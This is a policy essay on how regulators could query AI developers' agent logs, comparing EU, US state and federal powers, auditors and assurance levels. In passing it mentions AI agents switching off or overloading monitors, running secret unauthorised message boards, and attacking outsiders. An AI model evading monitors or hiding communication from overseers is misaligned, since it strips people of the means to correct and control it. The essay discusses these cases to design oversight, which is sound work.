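Medical research gives some idea of how much work standardisation takes. Weeks and Pardee (2019) say in *Learning to Share Health Care Data* that converting hospital and insurance records to a common format takes enough effort to limit how many organisations can take part in some studies. Finster and colleagues note that switching formats later takes more time and money and can lose information.

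The conversion also needs regular checks. One American network of health care systems combines automatic checks like Sentinel's with regular comparisons between sites, because a field can pass every automatic check and still mean different things at different sites. For AI logs, the automatic checks could look for a run whose end time is earlier than its start time, or a flag dated before the company installed the monitor that produced it.

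Most of Sentinel's partners do this one to four times a year, but an AI company might have to do it every week. Assuming each round took five working days, four rounds would take 20 days a year and weekly rounds would take 260, more than a full-time job. An AI company would therefore have to automate most of the work. That should be easier than in medicine, because software writes the logs and nobody has to interpret a doctor's billing codes.

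A company also doesn't have to reorganise its own records for each regulator. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health care organisation, keeps one detailed research database. Its regional centres can use centrally maintained programs to convert that data into Sentinel's format and that of another research network. An AI developer could keep its own detailed logs and write one conversion program for each regulator's format. It would have to update those programs when its log format changed, but its engineers could keep using the records they know.

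### The dispute over fixed standards

Fixed standards would make results easier to compare and queries reusable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) acknowledges that results are hard to compare because assessors lack technical standards and design their studies differently. With a shared format, an auditor could write a query once and send it to every developer, and any mistake in it would need correcting only once. Outsiders could also repeat an old query on new data, which is the simplest way to see whether a problem is growing.

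The first argument against common standards is that they age quickly. As the network said at the time, the school mathematics test from the 2024 trial was probably already too easy to separate the best models. A limit of 2.5 million tokens was enough for the two models in the third exercise, but Seah and colleagues warn that it could make a more capable model look weaker than it is. The network's 2026 guide leaves out tests of agents, although companies were already using agents widely. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network will turn to agents next.

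Developers can also train towards a fixed test. This is a good reason to keep the questions secret, but a weaker reason to keep the format secret, since a company learns nothing about the questions from knowing that the log must record the token limit. The Canadian institute similarly wants evaluators to be open about their purpose and methods but to withhold dangerous datasets and details of successful attacks.

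Companies can still game definitions. If a flag means "the agent switched off a monitor", a company could train its agents never to do that, yet miss an agent that overloads the monitor until it stops working. The company might not intend this, because its engineers would naturally try to improve the number that the regulator reads.

Standards also tend to favour whatever is easy to count. The network's own guide warns that automatic marking can lead testers to measure abilities that a machine can score instead of the ones they care about. Counting how often a model refuses requests is much easier than judging whether it gave a frightened person good advice, so a regulator that collected only standard figures would learn a lot about refusals but little about the quality of the advice.

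There is also disagreement about how strictly to fix test conditions. If every model gets the same prompt, one may do badly simply because the prompt doesn't suit it. If each tester may look for the best prompt, the results will depend partly on the tester's skill and patience. The network's guide sensibly recommends always using the same scoring rules, but lets testers adapt the prompts and settings when they want to know the most a model can do. Testers should record each change and choose prompts using different questions from those that produce the final score.

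### A small common core

These objections count more against a large standard than a small one. A regulator could require a few fields from every developer and ask one-off questions about everything else. The required fields might include the start and end of each run, the exact model version, the product or internal use, the available tools and limits, how the run ended, and any flags with the version of the monitor that raised them. Each company would also report how its monitors performed on a shared set of test transcripts.

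The history of health data supports starting small. An American vaccine safety network launched its shared data around 2001 with three subjects: visits to doctors and hospitals, insurance enrolment, and vaccines. Later networks added prescriptions, laboratory results, deaths and many other subjects. Weeks and Pardee found that the basic subjects stayed very similar for decades, even as medicine and the available data changed.

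AI is unlikely to be as stable. A death or a prescription means much the same as it did in 2001, but a "run" may mean something else once thousands of agents work together for weeks. The core will therefore need revision, and each revision will break the comparison with earlier years unless someone measures its effect. As with a new safety filter, the developer could run the old and new definitions side by side. If the old one gives 120 flags and the new one 150, an analyst can multiply earlier counts by 1.25 to get a rough comparison.

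A small core also has to be protected from additions. Finster and colleagues point out that the freedom to extend a data model conflicts with the strong central control that lets one query run everywhere. If each developer may add its own values to a required field, the field will soon mean something different at each company. Extra fields are less of a problem as long as the required ones keep their meaning.

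For one-off questions, the auditor would write code for a single company's records, as the researchers did at LinkedIn and Dailymotion. The answer could not be compared with other companies' answers, but some of the most important questions are about events that nobody foresaw when designing a standard. A format designed in early 2026 would probably have had no field for secret message boards run by a company's own agents. Investigators could study the case at OpenAI only because the company still had the messages and transcripts. After such an event, a regulator could add a field for unauthorised communication between agents and ask every developer to search for it.

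## Who can send the question and require an answer

A regulator can have a shared log format and a carefully written query and still get no answer. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute in September 2026. Kelly counted a second refusal within a month. The institute is part of the British government, but it tests models by agreement and could not require Anthropic to submit the model.

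### Five powers

Suppose a regulator wants to know how often companies' AI agents sent each other messages through unauthorised channels in the past three months. It needs the power to do five things:

1. Choose the question, including the period, the products and the definitions. A company that chooses them can leave out the team with the problem.
2. Compel an answer by a deadline. If bad news would force a company to withdraw a model that earns €20 million a day, a month's delay is worth €600 million, so a small fixed fine won't make it hurry.
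3. Require companies to keep records. This duty has to come first, because no later order can bring back a deleted transcript.
4. Inspect when an answer is doubtful, for example by rerunning a sample or interviewing the engineers who maintain the log.
5. Publish the answer, or at least enough of it for customers and other governments to act on.

Sentinel's data partners take part by agreement, and if their records are insufficient, FDA can turn to the drug's manufacturer. An AI regulator has nobody else to turn to, so it depends much more on legal powers over the company that holds the records.

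### What EU law allows

The EU's AI Act comes closest to the full list. *Article 91* (AI Act Service Desk) lets the European Commission request a company's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. *Article 92* (AI Act Service Desk) lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself or have independent experts do so.

Under Article 92, as reproduced on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the AI Office may evaluate a model only if the information already gathered is insufficient to assess compliance or the office is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU. The first condition resembles the FDA's rule that it must try existing records before ordering a new study. The Commission may ask for access through an API, the interface that software uses to query a model, or through other technical means, including source code. Its request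 must set a deadline and state the fines for refusing, according to Blue Note Logic's *Power to conduct evaluations*.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases.

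The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that they went to dozens of companies, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

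The Commission could probably use Article 91 to ask for a count from a company's logs. It is less clear whether the Commission could make the company run the Commission's own program on those logs, because Article 92 is about access to the model. If the company wrote the program, it would in practice decide what counted as an unauthorised message.

Inspectors may need more than source code, because confirming that customers get the tested model would require examining the weights and the machines that run them. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reports that draft procedural rules covered both the weights and the machines. The regulation on EUR-Lex restates the power to request access through APIs or other technical means, including source code.

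The EU has weaker rules on records. Companies that sign the Code of Practice keep their model documentation for ten years, but that duty does not cover a full log of conversations or agent transcripts. The Act also excludes research, testing and development on a model before the company puts it on the market, so it is unclear how far the Commission could question a company about agents it uses only internally, even though their transcripts may be the records best suited to a query.

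The Code also requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. Each company chooses its own evaluator and is exempt in some cases, such as when it searches early and finds nobody qualified.

### What the American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure and does not let the state send a query of its own. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must also send the state a summary of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the full version for five years, which is the closest the act comes to a record-keeping rule.

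The incident reports also cover a narrow range of events. According to Goyal and colleagues, the definition of an incident centres on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, so it left out the attack on Hugging Face.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) says that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation can be up to $1 million. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 11 minutes, so the fine would matter mostly because of the publicity it brought.

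Illinois goes furthest. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audit requirement begins in 2028. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the campaign group Transparency Coalition, compares such auditors to accounting firms.

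The wording that Charnock and colleagues quote has two limits. A developer must "annually retain a third party", so it hires its own auditor. The audit covers "compliance with the requirements of this Section", so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass by following it.

Even so, a compliance audit could be the first routine use of distributed queries. If a developer promises in its framework to monitor all internal agents, the auditor could send a program that counts the runs without a working monitor. Breaking the count down by type of work could expose a gap like the one in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests.

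### Voluntary federal rules and proposed laws

An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework to give the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). CAISI, the AI centre at the US standards agency, already had agreements to evaluate early versions of models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

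The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline and briefed companies on it, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish it. The administration has since declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore cannot check what the government may ask or what happens if a company says no.

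According to Lawfare's article, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Export controls can stop a company from offering a model, but they give a regulator no regular way to learn what the model has been doing.

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord created no legal duty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called it "morally binding".

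The accord also does not specify who may be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does omit these requirements.

Members of Congress have proposed stronger powers, none of which was law on 5 December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

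| Proposal | Status | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Proposed and since revised; not law | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Proposed; not law | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Places government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties |

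Under most laws a company can keep selling its model while it delays an answer, but under the MONITOR Act's advance approval, delaying an answer could also delay the company's own release. The regulator would have no such leverage over a model that the company never intends to release. Evaluators inside the company could examine those models too, but most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

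A fourth text, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, is a June 2026 discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office. It has a section on audits by "independent verification organizations" and another on protecting whistleblowers.

The rules already adopted compare as follows with the five powers.

| Regime | Choose the question | Compel an answer | Keep records | Inspect | Publish |
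|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, to assess compliance or serious risk | Yes, with deadlines and fines | Documentation, but not full logs | Yes, through access to the model | Limited by protection of trade secrets |
| California and New York | Mostly no | Fixed reports only | Mainly documents that companies write | No routine inspections | Companies publish their frameworks |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Only within a compliance audit | Through the yearly audit | Mainly documents that companies write | Through an auditor the developer hires | Companies publish their frameworks |
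| US federal framework | Terms secret | No, participation is voluntary | Terms secret | By agreement | No, so far |

None of them requires companies to keep logs in a form that a common query could search. A legislator who wanted distributed queries would probably have to start with that requirement, because later queries could not cover the months before it took effect.

### Who should run the queries

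Whoever holds the legal powers could leave the daily work to a government institute, a private auditor paid by the developer, or an independent coordinating centre like Sentinel's.

| | Government institute | Private auditor paid by the developer | Independent coordinating centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Can use classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, but competes with companies for staff | Can specialise and hire quickly | Strong on data and statistics, weaker on each company's systems |
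| Independence | Free of the developer's money, but open to political pressure | Depends on the client for its next contract | High, if companies can't choose its staff or questions |
| Security | Can protect dangerous tests, but is a target for spies | Sees deep secrets, perhaps at several companies | Holds mostly summaries |
| Funding | Public budget | Fees from the developer | A levy or public grant |

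Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit, partly because governments may lack the technical expertise, capacity and agility to do the work alone. Private auditors have limitations too. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) describes widespread questions about the state of the science and the field's independence. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

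Some established assurance firms are adapting. Desai describes a joint offering that combines SOC 2, a common examination of a company's security controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. This would suit the accord's third layer, though the tests could miss a model that the company replaces after a few weeks.

The bigger problem with private auditors is who pays them. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it but says that pooled or government funding would be better. Payment can matter even when auditors are honest, because a company that can choose among several firms may hire the one whose usual methods find the least. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and standard contract terms to prevent companies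 from choosing auditors this way.

They also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. The government would approve the new body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Companies and brokers must pay fees to fund the accounting board, but they do not choose its inspectors. An AI coordinating centre could use the same arrangement.

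The sums need not be large for this industry. IFP, an American think tank, recommends at least $84 million a year for CAISI. A 0.1% levy on developers with combined revenue of $84 billion would raise that amount. A levy fixed by law would be harder to cut after an embarrassing finding than a fee that the company negotiates every year.

Dividing the work looks better than giving it all to one operator. The regulator would hold the legal powers, the centre would send routine queries to every developer, and private auditors would investigate doubtful answers inside companies. The centre could assign those auditors and pay them from the levy. This arrangement would be slower because each transfer between organisations takes time. After a serious incident, the regulator should therefore be able to send its own people.

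### Four levels of assurance

An "independent audit" required by law can mean a week of interviews or years of inspection. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit justifies. Higher levels give auditors more access, which can include model internals, training processes, records of how the company divides its computing power, governance records and staff interviews.

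| Level | What the auditor can establish | What this demands of access | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | About the best that outside assessors were then getting | Feasible; recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with less reliance on its statements | More non-public information, covering the organisation as well as its models | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
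| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant risks, with few assumptions | Enough to check most important statements independently | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Enough to detect false or missing evidence throughout the company | Not yet feasible |

The assurance level depends on what the auditor can verify as well as on how much access it has. An auditor could receive ten million transcripts and still have to take the company's word that there were no others. A count the company computes with its own software would fit AAL-1 at best. The same count could support an audit at AAL-2 if the company had committed to its log in advance and the auditor had rerun a sample and traced events from other sources. For AAL-4, the auditor would also need to know about every machine that could run an unrecorded model.

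Regulators could match the AAL they require to the stakes. AAL-1 may be enough for a count that only shows where to look next, but a decision to let a company keep using an agent that has attacked outsiders warrants a much higher level. If regulators required AAL-4 from everyone now, nobody could comply.

### Developers' objections

Developers' main security objection is that every outsider is another possible source of leaks. Distributed queries address much of this concern because the records stay where they are, but inspectors sometimes need to enter the building. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising them and keeping them physically apart from unrelated work. Under supervision, though, an engineer may speak less freely about a broken monitor because a manager is in the room.

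Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that the companies have also discussed barring people who work inside one developer from working at another at the same time. This is reasonable for visitors who see source code. But if the restriction applied to a whole organisation, a coordinating centre couldn't do its job of sending the same query to every company. A centre that receives only counts from the companies doesn't need the restriction.

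Liability is a harder objection to answer, because a written finding can become evidence in a lawsuit. Complete immunity would encourage companies to cooperate but could leave injured people without a remedy. To avoid this, Brundage and colleagues propose narrower "safe harbors" for good-faith research and auditing that follows established practices. A law could, for example, keep an auditor's opinions out of court while leaving the underlying logs available to both sides. The company would then gain less by refusing an audit, since the most damaging facts would be open to discovery anyway.

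Cost matters most for small developers. If answering queries cost $5 million a year, it would take 1% of a company's revenue at $500 million and 0.01% at $50 billion. New York's revenue threshold exempts companies below $500 million. Desai warns that expensive audits could leave smaller firms unchecked, and recommends matching the requirements to the risk. Staff time is a burden even for the largest companies, and Charnock and colleagues suggest contract templates and a dedicated liaison to reduce it. A common query would also help, because engineers could automate an answer they had to give every month.

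### The dispute over publication

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators broad freedom to publish. Anthropic's chief executive said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". On 13 October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

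The companies were worried about trade secrets. Another person, who knew about past dealings with the companies, told Reuters that what a company considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge risk. For example, the public needs to know how many agents a company runs without human supervision to judge the danger, but a rival could use that number to learn how the company organises its research.

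Anthropic's and OpenAI's positions differed and were changing. According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved past that demand. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but that it reviews and approves reports from new ones until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI said that it does not want to approve entire reports, but that it usually removes confidential details and lets evaluators disclose when the cuts are large.

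A company that has the right to approve a report can also block it, and a new evaluator that wants more work has a reason to write something the company will approve. The right to remove details lets a company take out the evidence for a conclusion, though the conclusion itself stays in. Anthropic's distinction between familiar and new evaluators makes some sense, because inexperienced people are more likely to reveal a secret by accident. But it also gives the most freedom to the evaluators who have the longest relationship with Anthropic to protect.

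Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the public a summary or redacted report, and giving the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, regulators. If regulators always received the full report, a company could keep information from its competitors while still disclosing it to the state. Charnock and colleagues would also have the developer publish its plan for acting on the recommendations and report its progress, so that readers could follow a problem even if its technical details stayed secret.

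A regulator could settle some disputes by choosing who makes the final decision on a redaction. At present, the company whose conduct is under review usually makes it. An independent official with access to the full report could ask whether a number would help a competitor, and whether a range such as "between 1,000 and 5,000 agents" would protect the secret well enough.

Distributed queries can also reduce the conflict. Before the program runs, the regulator and the company can agree on exactly what the output will contain and how much of it the regulator will publish. The company may have a fair idea of the result, but it would have to argue for secrecy without being sure whether the result was bad.
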